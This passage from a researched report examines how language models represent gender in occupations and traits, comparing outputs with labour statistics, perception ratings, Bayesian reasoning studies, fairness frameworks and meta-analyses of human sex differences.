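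Such a margin could also have methodological causes. The labour statistics group together some jobs that the ratings separate, such as writers and authors, so the labour data are less precise. Kotek and colleagues likewise found closer agreement with people's ratings than with labour data (0.67 against 0.50 for "he", but only 0.49 against 0.46 for "she"). However, they chose occupations that earlier rating studies had found to be stereotypically male or female, which may have favoured the ratings.

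Bas (2024), in *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs*, found the opposite. She gave five OpenAI models sentences such as "Accountant maintains financial records and prepares budgets" and made them answer "male" or "female". All five came closer to the labour statistics than to people's perceptions. The conflict could be explained by a difference in method, since Chen and colleagues compared rankings, while Bas compared the probability a model gave each answer with a target percentage. To get a percentage from the perception data, she had to convert ratings on a seven-point scale that ran from "mostly female" to "mostly male", but someone who rates a job 6 out of 7 isn't estimating that 83% of its workers are men. She also compared the models with perceptions for 404 occupations and with labour statistics for 316, so the two comparisons do not cover the same jobs.

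People's beliefs about jobs are broadly right, so an average over a hundred or more jobs can hardly distinguish between the two benchmarks.

### Where the extra women come from

Chen and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning is the cause, because developers may have used it to correct for the scarcity of women in older text. As evidence, they cite GPT-2 XL, which predates the widespread use of such training and gave 82% of its stories a male protagonist. But GPT-2 XL differs from GPT-4o in nearly every other way, including its size and training text.

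Following one model through its training is more informative. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, did this with OLMo 3, a later version of the open model that Thaler and colleagues studied. They collected stories about workers in 15 occupations from the base model and from the model after each of three stages of fine-tuning. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. If half the base model's characters in a job were women, 76% would be women after the last stage. The order of jobs persisted here too, with carpenters the least likely to be women and secretaries the most.

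Fine-tuning seems to be a cause, then, but the evidence has two gaps. First, as with the older OLMo, the base model needed a different kind of prompt from the later versions, so the first and largest jump may be partly due to the wording. The odds still rose across the later stages, which shared a prompt, but the margins of error around the three figures overlap widely. Second, the researchers couldn't trace the shift to the example answers. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in those answers, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men.

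The surplus of women was present before fine-tuning in the OLMo 3 base model, which overrepresented women relative to the workforce in nearly all of 84 occupations. The base model in Thaler and colleagues' study, however, underrepresented women. The difference between the two base models must come from their earlier training or from how the researchers prompted them.

In other tasks, model outputs skew towards men. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found that image generators depicted only 1% to 18% of scientists as women, compared with 48% in labour statistics. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), four models that interpret pictures classified hairdressers as male in 88% to 97% of images when the person's gender was unclear, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*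 (2026) reports that models can reproduce a country's gender patterns on request but still favour men when they generate media in local languages. In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), models asked for the names of people in various professions named almost no women as engineers, plumbers or carpenters in either Persian or English.

A single fact about the workforce can't explain why models overrepresent women in one task and underrepresent them in another. These reversals are strong evidence that how a system is trained and prompted creates much of the gap.

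### How models describe the women they add

A model can write about more female engineers and still describe them differently from male ones. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 for biographies and personas in 63 occupations without mentioning gender. Women were more common in the responses than in the workforce, but the split between women and men was not even.

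The researchers then looked for words that were unusually common in the texts about one gender. Across many occupations, the texts about women featured words related to empathy, yoga, passion, inspiration and diversity, while those about men featured words related to sports. To check that these differences were about gender, the researchers generated a second set of texts with prompts that specified a woman or a man. The texts about women from the first set, whose prompts had not specified a gender, resembled the texts about women from the second, and the same was true for men. This held in every occupation and model that they could test, and the resemblance was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5.

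Raising the number of women did not remove the differences in how models write about women and men, and fine-tuning can add new ones. When Gadhia and colleagues specified the character's gender, each stage of fine-tuning made OLMo 3's stories about men more varied in content. Stories about women also became more varied after the first stage, but by less, and after the later two stages they were not clearly more varied than the base model's.

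But neither study shows that the models exaggerate, because neither compares the descriptions with real people. Women may well do more yoga than men, and female engineers may advocate for diversity more than their male colleagues do.

### Whether a story should match a census

A defender of the models can reply that fiction need not match the workforce. A novelist who makes an engineer a woman has made no mistake about engineers. Some of the researchers who use labour statistics largely agree. Gadhia and colleagues treat the statistics as a reference point rather than a target, and van der Linden and colleagues call them a descriptive baseline rather than an ideal. Bas writes that an even split of men and women may misrepresent the real workforce, but that matching the workforce may perpetuate stereotypes.

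The reply is right that a surplus of female engineers in a model's stories isn't an error just because it differs from the census. But the same reasoning weakens the view that models report real differences. If a story makes no claim about the workforce, a gender gap in a model's stories is not evidence about real women and men, even when it matches the real gap.

Creative freedom does not explain the pattern either. Ten models given no instruction about gender all shifted in the same direction while keeping the conventional gender ranking of occupations. A novelist decides a character's gender for one book, but a model that makes nearly every chef a woman gives nearly everyone who asks for a chef the same result.

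The reply fails altogether when the output is supposed to represent a population. Designers and product developers already use generated personas to represent the people they design for, so the proportions matter. If a team has Gemini 2.5 invent 1,000 American software developers, it can expect about 850 women, while a random sample of the real workforce would contain about 200.

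## The view that an accurate difference can still be bias

A model can get the facts about women and men right and still contribute to treating someone badly. If a company turns a woman down for a stressful job because women are slightly more anxious on average, she would still have the same complaint if the company measured the averages more precisely.

### Judging one person by an average

Most people would say the company wrongs her by turning her down. Some philosophers think that merely believing something about a person because of her sex can also wrong her. They call this *doxastic wronging*.

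A related idea, *moral encroachment*, is that moral stakes can raise the amount of evidence a belief needs. Practical stakes can have a similar effect. A cook who is fairly sure that a dish contains no nuts can serve it to most guests, but should check the packet before serving it to someone with an allergy. Rima Basu, Sarah Moss and Renée Bolinger are among the philosophers who defend versions of moral encroachment. On this view, a hospital visitor who assumes a woman in scrubs is a nurse may be right more often than not, but the statistic could still be too little evidence, because if she is a doctor, the mistake would slight her in a way familiar to female doctors.

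Tamar Gendler has written about how such cases create a conflict between accuracy and equality. A visitor who uses the statistics will guess correctly more often than one who ignores them, but will treat women and men differently.

Other philosophers reply that beliefs should depend only on evidence. If the woman has a 60% chance of being a nurse, the visitor should be 60% confident that she is one. The fact that a wrong guess would insult her does not make her more likely to be a doctor. These philosophers think the visitor does wrong only by acting on the guess, for example by asking her to fetch the doctor.

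This reply is convincing for probabilities but less so for definite conclusions. A visitor who concludes "she is the nurse" rather than "she is probably a nurse" has ruled out that she is a doctor. Language models often draw the definite conclusion. In Kotek and colleagues' study, the models picked the nurse as the person "she" referred to and seldom mentioned the ambiguity.

It is less clear how this applies to software. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) compares a judge's belief about a defendant named Brisha with a prediction about her from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The paper treats Brisha as wronged in both cases, but leaves open whether a program can be the one that wrongs her. For chatbots, this question may not matter much in practice. A model's rating goes to whoever requested it, unlike a prejudice that a person keeps private, so even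 someone who thinks beliefs alone never wrong anybody can object to what a company does with the rating.

### What a fact about the person changes

The conflict between accuracy and equality shrinks as evidence about the individual accumulates. Suppose a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Before anyone knows more about them, the man has a 60% chance of being the doctor and the woman 40%. These are *base rates*, which describe how common something is in a group before anything is known about the individual. Suppose also that 20% of doctors perform surgery and 1% of nurses do, whatever their sex. Bayes's theorem gives the odds that someone who has operated is the doctor:

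$$\frac{P(\text{doctor} \mid \text{operated})}{P(\text{nurse} \mid \text{operated})} = \frac{P(\text{doctor})}{P(\text{nurse})} \times \frac{P(\text{operated} \mid \text{doctor})}{P(\text{operated} \mid \text{nurse})}$$

The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, is 20 for both people. If the man operated, his odds are 60/40 × 20, or 30 to 1. If the woman operated, hers are 40/60 × 20, or about 13 to 1. The table shows these odds as percentages, then shows the percentages after adding a second, independent fact that is also 20 times as common among doctors.

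| What is known about the person | Chance of being the doctor, if a man | Chance of being the doctor, if a woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person's sex | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| The person operated | 96.8% | 93.0% | 3.8 points |
| The person operated, and the second fact | 99.8% | 99.6% | 0.2 points |

So individuating information nearly closes the gap in probability, but eliminates it only if the information is conclusive. The man's odds are still 2.25 times the woman's in every row.

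A gap of under 4 points can lead to opposite decisions when a system uses a cut-off. If a security system admits anyone with at least a 95% chance of being a doctor, it admits the man who operated and stops the woman who did the same. With a cut-off of 90%, it admits both. A better system would read their badges. When checking is that easy, people who accept moral encroachment and people who are simply cautious would both check.

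If nurses never operated, the likelihood ratio would be infinite. The man and the woman would both certainly be doctors, so their sex would make no difference.

### Whether people and models condemn their own reasoning

Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, studied how people react to the small gap that remains. They told 199 participants that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and 93% said the two were equally likely to be doctors. The participants then read about "Person X", who said the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this statement was on scales from 1 to 7, and the average rating was 2.28. In another experiment, participants could share 30 cents with Person X. They gave an average of 4 cents if Person X had said the man was more likely to be a doctor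 and 10 cents if Person X had said the two were equally likely.

When the researchers asked for probabilities, participants themselves favoured the man. Those who learned that the man had operated gave him an 86% chance of being the doctor, while those who learned that the woman had operated gave her 78%. Applying Bayes's theorem to their own estimates of the base rates and of how many doctors and nurses operate gives 88% for the man and 72% for the woman, so participants rated the woman's chance somewhat higher than their estimates implied.

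In the last experiment, 348 people did both tasks. On average, they gave a man who had spoken to air traffic control a 90% chance of being a pilot rather than a flight attendant, and gave a woman who had done the same a 68% chance. Then 79% of them said that a man and a woman who had performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors, and on average they rated Person X below the midpoint of the scale. Even those who gave Person X the lowest possible ratings thought the man was more likely than the woman to be a pilot, at about 92% compared with 81%.

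These answers are coherent but not necessarily accurate, because Bayes's theorem tests only whether a conclusion follows from a person's own estimates. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that people treated the radio contact as weaker evidence about women. Among participants whose likelihood ratios were finite, the typical ratio was 9 for a man and 4 for a woman. Participants started by giving the woman a lower chance of being the pilot, and then gave the same conduct less weight. If flight attendants hardly ever speak to air traffic control, 68% is far too low, even though it follows from the participants' estimates.

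Cao and colleagues suggest that their participants may not have been hypocritical. A feminist statistician and a sexist could both say that the man is more likely to be a doctor, and participants may have thought Person X was more likely to be a sexist. In that case, they too would have been using a base rate, about how often people who say such things are sexist. The researchers add that participants would still be demanding an equal judgement that they did not make themselves.

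The reaction also depends on the job. When the question was about butchers, firefighters or construction workers, at least a third of participants agreed that the man was more likely to hold the job, and ratings of Person X were close to neutral. Women make up a similar share of butchers and doctors, so the statistics alone cannot explain the difference. Cao and colleagues suggest that the status of the profession, or stronger norms of gender equality in medicine, may explain it.

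Vitali and Banaji gave the same tasks to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the table, the hospital answers come from 420 sessions per model, and the pilot answers and ratings come from a separate 840.

| Average answer | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the man is the doctor, before anyone operates | 70% | 72% | 64% |
| Chance that a man who operated is the doctor | 86% | 96% | 98% |
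| Chance that a woman who operated is the doctor | 78% | 95% | 99% |
| Chance that a man who spoke to air traffic control is the pilot | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| Chance that a woman who did so is the pilot | 68% | 92% | 95% |
| Rating of Person X, from 1 to 7 | 3.29 | 2.15 | 1.01 |

Both models used gender base rates in their starting estimates and rated Person X more harshly than people did. In a version of the sharing game, Claude gave Person X nothing in all 210 sessions where Person X had favoured the man, and 15 cents in all 210 where Person X had called the two equal. GPT-4o gave about 14 cents in the first case and 15 in the second. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models show the same hypocrisy as people, but to a greater degree.

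That conclusion is too strong for the hospital case. When the researchers asked what share of nurses perform surgery, Claude answered zero in every session and GPT-4o did so in 99.3% of them. If nurses never operate, a man and a woman who have operated are equally certain to be doctors. By the models' own figures, Person X's claim was false, and it was consistent to call it inaccurate. The models' own hospital answers were also nearly equal for the two sexes, and Claude's slightly favoured the woman. (The figures about nurses come from different sessions from the ratings, so the comparison is with what each model usually answers, rather than with what it had just written.)

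People have less of an excuse, because about two thirds of them thought that some nurses operate. By their own figures, then, base rates still mattered.

The models' pilot answers are harder to defend. In more than 90% of sessions, both models put the share of flight attendants who speak to air traffic control at zero, which makes anyone who does so certain to be a pilot. Yet they gave the woman a chance 4 to 6 points lower than the man's. The models' answers were inconsistent, since they depended on gender in one case and condemned Person X for using it in another. But both judgements were mistaken by the models' own figures, so this is not a case of making a sound judgement and then condemning it. When the models first estimated how many pilots and flight attendants speak to air traffic control, their median answer rose from 95% to 100%.

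The defence also fails for some jobs. Many people who carve up a pig are not butchers, so base rates still matter for that job, yet both models also rated Person X below the midpoint for butchers, firefighters and construction workers. The models were also wrong about nurses. Cao and colleagues point out that nurses do perform some surgery, such as removing skin cancers. With the 1% in the worked example, Person X would be right by about 4 points.

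### Differences that come from unequal roles

An accurate difference can cause problems even when nobody misjudges an individual. The difference may result from unequal treatment, and a model that repeats it may help it persist.

Social role theory describes how this could happen. Eagly's part of the theory is that people infer traits from the roles they observe. According to *Gender at Work Across Nations*, people see these traits as innate and stable. These beliefs affect how people treat women and men, which can steer them back into the same roles.

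Nater, Miller, Eagly and Sczesny (2026) provide the multinational evidence that beliefs about women and men follow their social roles. According to the University of Bern's *Gender stereotypes reflect what women and men do in their society*, they analysed opinion polls from 22 nations in 1995 and 40 in 2023, with more than 25,000 respondents. In every nation, most respondents associated qualities such as ambition and courage more with men, and qualities such as affection and social skill more with women. In most nations, they thought women and men were equally competent.

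More people believed that women are the warmer sex in nations where women were more concentrated in care and service jobs. More people believed that the sexes are equally competent in nations where women earned more university degrees. Women's political power had a less obvious effect. According to Northwestern University, people saw women as warmer but not as more assertive in nations where more women headed government agencies. The researchers think this is because women run agencies for families and children more often than agencies for finance or defence.

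Eagly says that gender stereotypes "are not fiction", and Nater calls them "relatively adequate" for everyday life, but both say that the stereotypes do harm. Nater gives the example of a superb rocket engineer whom people judge harshly because she is a woman. Eagly says that stereotypes discourage equal opportunity and waste talent.

However, comparing nations cannot show whether the roles or the stereotypes came first. Doing care work may make people see women as warm, or the belief that women are warm may lead women into care work, and social role theory expects both. PsyPost's *Economic development strengthens gender stereotypes on career and family, study finds* reports a study of data from 2005 to 2020, in which people in richer countries more strongly associated men with careers and women with family. This complicates the theory but doesn't directly contradict it, because a rich country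 can still have very unequal roles and the study measured associations rather than beliefs about character. The result is evidence against the simpler idea that stereotypes fade as countries develop.

Accurate advice from a model can perpetuate a difference between groups. Suppose that women in some job typically ask for $90,000 and men for $100,000, and a chatbot correctly tells each user what people of their sex usually request. If users follow its advice, the gap will still be $10,000 next year, even if its original cause has disappeared. Born and colleagues found that models propose lower salary targets for women than for equally qualified men, which would be troubling for this reason even if women do ask for less.

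But people who want to remove a difference need to know about it. A chatbot that told an economist that women and men earn the same would hide the discrimination the economist was looking for. Nater herself argues that campaigns against stereotypes will probably succeed only if women's and men's positions become more equal, and nobody can check whether they have without accurate figures. The argument from unequal roles is therefore stronger against recommendations than against reports. But a report can also work as a recommendation, as when a chatbot tells a woman deciding what salary to ask for that "women in this job usually ask for $90,000."

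### What a measurement is taken to show

The difference in anxiety between women and men, which this report has so far treated as a fact, is strictly a difference in questionnaire scores. Inferring a difference in anxiety from those scores requires a further assumption.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the quality that a decision-maker cares about from the thing that somebody can measure. A college may want students with grit but have only their answers to a survey about grit. Since nobody can observe the quality directly, anyone who wants to make a fair decision has to assume something about how it relates to the measurement. Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions, which they call worldviews:

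- **"What you see is what you get"** means that the measurement reflects the quality closely, so a difference in scores is a real difference.
- **"We're all equal"** means that the groups have essentially the same distribution of the quality, so a difference in scores comes from the way society or the test treats them.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of software that predicts reoffending. Courts can count arrests but not crimes, so if the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the records will show a difference in reoffending even where none exists. A program that learns from those records will repeat the difference.

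Each worldview supports a different rule of fairness. Friedler and colleagues prove that if the measurements are faithful, treating people with similar scores similarly is fair. If the groups are equal, giving them similar outcomes avoids discrimination. Choosing the wrong assumption causes harm, because requiring equal outcomes for groups that truly differ would penalise members of the group that does better at the task, and trusting a skewed test would penalise the group it underrates.

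Suppose the questionnaire and the model both show a gap of 4 points. The model matches the human baseline exactly, but its error depends on what that baseline measures.

| Assumption about the questionnaire | Real gap in anxiety | Gap due to the way people answer | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What you see is what you get | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Part of the gap is real | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| We're all equal | 0 | 4 | 4 |

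The middle row shows that neither worldview has to be entirely right. Friedler and colleagues note that a biased measurement can exaggerate a real difference. It could also hide one if women played down their anxiety more than men did.

One reply is that the choice between the worldviews should depend on evidence, because somebody who attributes every measured difference to the measurement could never discover a real one. Researchers can compare questionnaires with other measures that have different weaknesses. If several agree, it is less likely that all of them are skewed in the same way. The problem is also much smaller for some subjects than for others, since a count of female plumbers needs far less interpretation than an anxiety score.

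Friedler and colleagues also give "we're all equal" a second meaning. A college may accept that two groups of applicants differ in achievement but decide to treat them as equal because the difference comes from things the applicants could not control, such as the quality of local schools. This is a moral choice, so evidence alone cannot settle it. According to *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), many disputes over mathematical definitions of fairness come down to this choice. One side attributes a difference to personal choices or some other harmless cause, and the other attributes it to injustice. A developer who adopts the second meaning has a reason to make the model ignore a group difference when it recommends applicants, but no reason to make it deny that the difference exists.

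### When ignoring a difference is the mistake

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that training a model never to distinguish between women and men causes errors. American law, for example, makes men but not women subject to a military draft, so a model that gives the same answer for both is wrong. The researchers reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 treat ignoring group differences as the ideal.

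They therefore wrote eight tests of 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. *Difference awareness* is the share of the first half that a model gets right. *Contextual awareness* falls when a model draws distinctions where it should not:

$$\text{contextual awareness} = \frac{\text{correct distinctions}}{\text{correct distinctions} + \text{distinctions where none belongs}}$$

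A model that draws 700 of the 1,000 correct distinctions, and another 300 where it should draw none, scores 0.7 for both difference awareness and contextual awareness. A model that favours one group or another in every answer, and picks the right group whenever there is one, scores 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

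Adding any of four instructions to be unbiased to the prompts of three larger models lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. It fell most on questions about values, but it also fell on factual questions. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would, after the instruction, answer that neither sex was. Here an attempt to prevent unequal treatment created statistical bias. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

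The scores combine questions about gender, race, religion and other characteristics, so they do not show how large the problem is for gender alone. Four of the tests also depend on values that a reader may reject, such as the view that employers should try harder to recruit groups that are scarce in an occupation, though the four factual tests are harder to dispute.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models can often recognise the relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. It tested a method in which a model first identifies which group differences matter in the situation and then decides. Across ten models and four benchmarks, this worked significantly better than deciding in one step. The improvement suggests that the models already had at least some of the knowledge, although telling a model to look for differences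 also hints that there may be some to find.

Wang and colleagues recommend separating questions of fact from questions of value, because a model's output can include the fact that few engineers are women without favoring a man for an engineering job. A prompt such as "The woman worked as" fits neither category, since it doesn't specify whether the continuation should match the world as it is or as it should be. The researchers did not write tests for such prompts because the prompts have no right answer.

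Translation raises the same problem. Turkish uses one pronoun, *o*, for both women and men. Cao and colleagues reported that Google translated "o bir doktor" as "He is a doctor" and the corresponding sentence about a nurse as "She is a nurse". Both pronouns were the more likely guess but would be wrong for many people. Wang and colleagues point to a later solution, in which the translator offers both "he" and "she" and lets the user choose, since the user may know which is right.

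## How large human gender differences are and how firm the baseline is

Showing that a model exaggerates a gender gap requires a real human figure to replace the invented 4 points on the anxiety scale. For most psychological traits, that figure comes from a meta-analysis. *The Gender Similarities Hypothesis* (Hyde, 2005) lists one in which women scored higher than men on anxiety, with *d* = 0.32. That is about 6 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 20. How reliable such a figure is depends on how researchers arrived at it.

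Because the sign of *d* varies from author to author, the figures below have none, and the text states who scored higher.

### How a meta-analysis is made

Hyde describes how researchers look for every study of the question, compute *d* for each, take a weighted average, and check whether the studies agree.

The search already involves a good deal of judgement. For *A Systematic Review and New Analyses of the Gender-Equality Paradox*, researchers searched one database in February 2020 for psychology articles whose title, abstract or keywords mentioned both sex or gender differences and meta-analysis. They read the 857 resulting abstracts and applied six criteria, including data from more than five countries and more than 50 studies, samples or effect sizes. They were collecting meta-analyses rather than single studies, but the procedure is much the same. The search would have missed an article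 that reported a gender difference without using one of the search terms.

The weighted average is

$$\bar d = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the result of study *i* and $w_i$ its weight. Hyde describes weighting by sample size. Many researchers instead divide 1 by the sampling variance of each result, which gives nearly the same weights when every study has equal numbers of women and men and the differences are small. Here are three invented studies of anxiety.

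| Study | People | *d* (women higher) | People × *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.50 | 50 |
| B | 400 | 0.30 | 120 |
| C | 1,500 | 0.10 | 150 |
| All | 2,000 | 0.16 | 320 |

The simple average of the three results is 0.30. The weighted average is lower, at 320/2,000 = 0.16, because the largest study found the smallest difference.

To measure disagreement, researchers commonly calculate

$$Q = \sum_i w_i (d_i - \bar d)^2$$

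with weights of 1 over the variance, or about a quarter of the sample size here. If all the studies were measuring the same underlying difference, *Q* would on average be one less than the number of studies. With three studies that is 2, and the table gives 6.2, which chance alone would exceed only about one time in 20. Perhaps study A tested teenagers and study C tested pensioners. A careful researcher would then divide the studies by age and report separate averages, since 0.16 may describe neither group.

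Adding studies makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the variation between their results. Hall and colleagues (2025), for instance, brought together 1,188 effect sizes on how well women and men read other people's emotions. *The power of many small sex differences in cognition, personality, and interests* (Herlitz, Frostegård and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier estimates of women's advantage ranged from 0.07 to 0.47. An average over many tests estimates the general difference well, but it may be a poor baseline for a model that answers one particular test.

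### What the overviews found

Hyde collected 128 effect sizes from 46 meta-analyses. Of the 124 she could classify, 30% were close to zero (0.10 or less) and 48% were small (0.11 to 0.35). She concluded that women and men are similar on most psychological variables, though not all. Men threw much faster (an effect size of 2.18) and had more permissive attitudes to casual sex (0.81). Women scored much higher on tender-mindedness, a part of agreeableness (0.91).

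Zell, Krizan and Teeter repeated the overview in 2015 with 106 meta-analyses, which covered more than 12 million participants according to UNC Greensboro, Zell's university. They too found mostly small differences. But a third overview, by Archer in 2019, had quite different results. Eagly and Revelle (2022) compare the three in *Understanding the Magnitude of Psychological Differences Between Women and Men*.

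| Overview | Effect sizes | Small or close to zero | Average size of *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyde (2005) | 124 classified | 78% | not given |
| Zell and colleagues (2015) | 106, averaged from 386 | 85% | 0.21 |
| Archer (2019) | 146 | 40% | 0.43 |

Eagly and Revelle think the main reason is what each reviewer chose to include. Archer added crime statistics, such as a difference of 2.54 for killing someone of one's own sex, and left out most research on attitudes and on how people explain events. Hyde's list has eight separate entries, all from one meta-analysis, on whether people attribute success and failure to ability, effort, the task or luck. None of the eight exceeds 0.16, yet together they make up 6% of the entries on her list.

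The reviewers took different numbers from the same meta-analysis of children's temperament. It found that girls were ahead by 1.01 on effortful control, a broad measure of self-regulation, while most of the specific measures showed small gaps. Archer included the 1.01. Hyde left it out of a later review and cited some of the smaller figures, and Zell and colleagues used an overall average of 0.16.

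The figure "78% of gender differences are small" describes the whole list of differences that were counted. It is a good reason not to assume that women and men differ greatly on a trait before looking it up, but it can't be used as the baseline for any particular trait.

Psychologists also disagree about whether a small *d* is unimportant. Robert Rosenthal pointed out that effects that look modest statistically can matter a great deal in medicine. By his method, *d* = 0.2 is equivalent to a treatment that raises survival from 45% to 55%. Hyde mentions this example and still calls the effect small. Most patients would not call it small, but she is right that a wrong conclusion about self-esteem does less harm than one about cancer.

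### How small differences add up

Eagly and Revelle argue that similarity and difference can both correctly describe the same data. A narrow measure, such as one question, reflects many influences besides gender. Averaging several questions cancels some of those influences but preserves a gender difference that runs in the same direction on every question.

They derive the equation for correlations, and it can be rewritten for *d*. Suppose each of *k* indicators shows the same difference *d*, and any two of them correlate at *r* within each sex. Give every indicator a standard deviation of 1. When someone adds them up, the gap between the two group means is *kd*, and the variance of the total within each sex is *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*. The composite therefore has

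$$d_{\text{composite}} = \frac{kd}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)r}}$$

Ten indicators that each have *d* = 0.3 and correlate with one another at *r* = .2 give a combined difference of 3/√28, or about 0.57. The table shows how much this result depends on the number of indicators and their correlations.

| Indicators, each with *d* = 0.3 | Uncorrelated | Correlated at .2 | Correlated at .5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
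| 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 2.12 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

When indicators are correlated, the gain from adding more soon levels off. At *r* = .2, the composite difference cannot exceed 0.3/√.2, or 0.67, no matter how many questions are added.

Real data also show larger gaps when measures are combined. In a study of children in New Zealand, boys scored higher than girls by an average of 0.25 on specific kinds of antisocial behaviour and by 0.49 on an index that combined seven measures. Eagly and Revelle also reanalysed the answers of 576 Austrians about everyday behaviours such as ironing and changing fuses. The average gap was 0.67 for a single behaviour and 2.89 for all of them combined. The Austrian result is less impressive than it looks, because the researcher who wrote the questionnaire chose behaviours that people consider typical of one sex.

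Combining measures can also hide differences. Within extraversion, women tend to score higher on warmth and men on dominance, so the overall gap is small. If women scored 0.3 higher on five of the ten indicators and men scored 0.3 higher on the other five, the composite would show no difference.

A broader comparison avoids this cancelling by measuring the distance between the average woman and the average man across several traits at once. Psychologists call this distance *D*. When the traits are uncorrelated it works like distance on a map:

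$$D = \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_k^2}$$

In one large sample of students, the gaps between men and women on the Big Five traits were 0.28, 0.22, 0.49, 0.08 and 0.16 standard deviations, an average of about 0.25. If the traits were uncorrelated, the combined gap would be the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, or 0.63. Allowing for the correlations between traits raises it to 0.84.

In *The Distance Between Mars and Venus*, Del Giudice, Booth and Irwing (2012) applied the method to about 10,000 Americans, using a questionnaire that measured more traits, each more narrowly defined. The raw scores gave *D* = 1.49, and correcting for measurement error raised it to 2.71. They put the overlap between women and men at 10%. That figure uses a stricter definition of overlap than the table in the first section, which would give about 18%. Hyde also uses the stricter definition, so she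 reports 85% overlap at *d* = 0.2 rather than 92%. Much of the distance came from one trait, sensitivity. Without it, *D* fell from 2.71 to 1.71.

*D* is a legitimate measure of how far apart women and men are in personality as a whole, but it is a bad baseline for most model outputs. It has no direction, so it doesn't show who scores higher on any trait, and adding another trait can raise it but never lower it.

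A large *D* also does not make it easier to predict a single trait from a person's sex. Herlitz and colleagues gave 2,767 Swedes aged 35 to 45 thirteen tests and questionnaires. Ten of the gaps were between 0.10 and 0.44, two spatial tasks had gaps of about 0.7, and interest in things such as machines had a gap of 1.11. A statistical model using all thirteen scores correctly identified a participant's sex 80% of the time, and about 70% of the time without three of the strongest predictors. That model used many scores to predict sex, whereas a chatbot that knows only that a user is a woman can use only the gap for a given trait to predict that trait.

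Gender gaps in models and humans should be compared on the same kind of score, either single questions or totals. Suppose humans show a gap of 0.3 on each of ten questions, their answers correlate at .2, and a model reproduces both the gaps and the correlations. The model's total score will show a gap of 0.57, just as the human total does. A researcher who compares that total with the human figure for single questions will wrongly report that the model nearly doubles the real difference. Comparing totals can also mislead. If the model's answers correlate at .5 instead, its total will show a gap of 0.40, and it will seem to understate the human difference even though it matches the gap on every question.

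### Moral judgement

Persona studies often ask models to make moral judgements, an area where psychologists had already proposed a gender difference. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, whose original research included only male subjects, described moral development as a series of stages with reasoning from abstract principles at the top. *The moral justification scale* (2000) recounts Carol Gilligan's objection that this ranking penalised people who focus on how a decision affects relationships. In a 1982 book, she argued that women tend to speak in a moral "voice" of care and men in one of justice.

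Jaffee and Hyde's meta-analysis, *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (2000), found that women used care reasoning more than men did, by 0.28 standard deviations, and men used justice reasoning more than women did, by 0.19. Both differences were in the direction Gilligan had claimed. But with a difference of 0.28, a randomly chosen woman would use more care reasoning than a randomly chosen man only about 58% of the time, so the results don't support the idea that care belongs mainly to women and justice to men. The results also varied between studies, and the study features that Jaffee and Hyde examined explained only 16% of that variation for care and 17% for justice.

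The gap is wider in sacrificial dilemmas, in which people judge whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save several. Philosophers call a judgement *utilitarian* if it depends on the consequences, and *deontological* if it depends on whether the act breaks a moral rule. Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski (2015), in *Gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas*, reanalysed 40 studies with 6,100 participants and found that men preferred utilitarian over deontological judgements more strongly than women did, by 0.52 standard deviations.

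That number has two possible explanations, because someone who refuses to harm the one person might be strongly averse to causing harm or might care little about the number saved. As Gawronski, Conway and colleagues explain, a standard dilemma sets the two principles against each other, so a single answer counts as more of one and less of the other. Their method, *process dissociation*, adds dilemmas in which the harm does not serve a greater good and both principles condemn it. Let *U* be the chance that consequences decide a person's answer, and *N* the chance that a moral norm against harm decides it when consequences don't. Then

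$$P(\text{reject harm} \mid \text{both principles condemn it}) = U + (1-U)N$$

$$P(\text{reject harm} \mid \text{the principles conflict}) = (1-U)N$$

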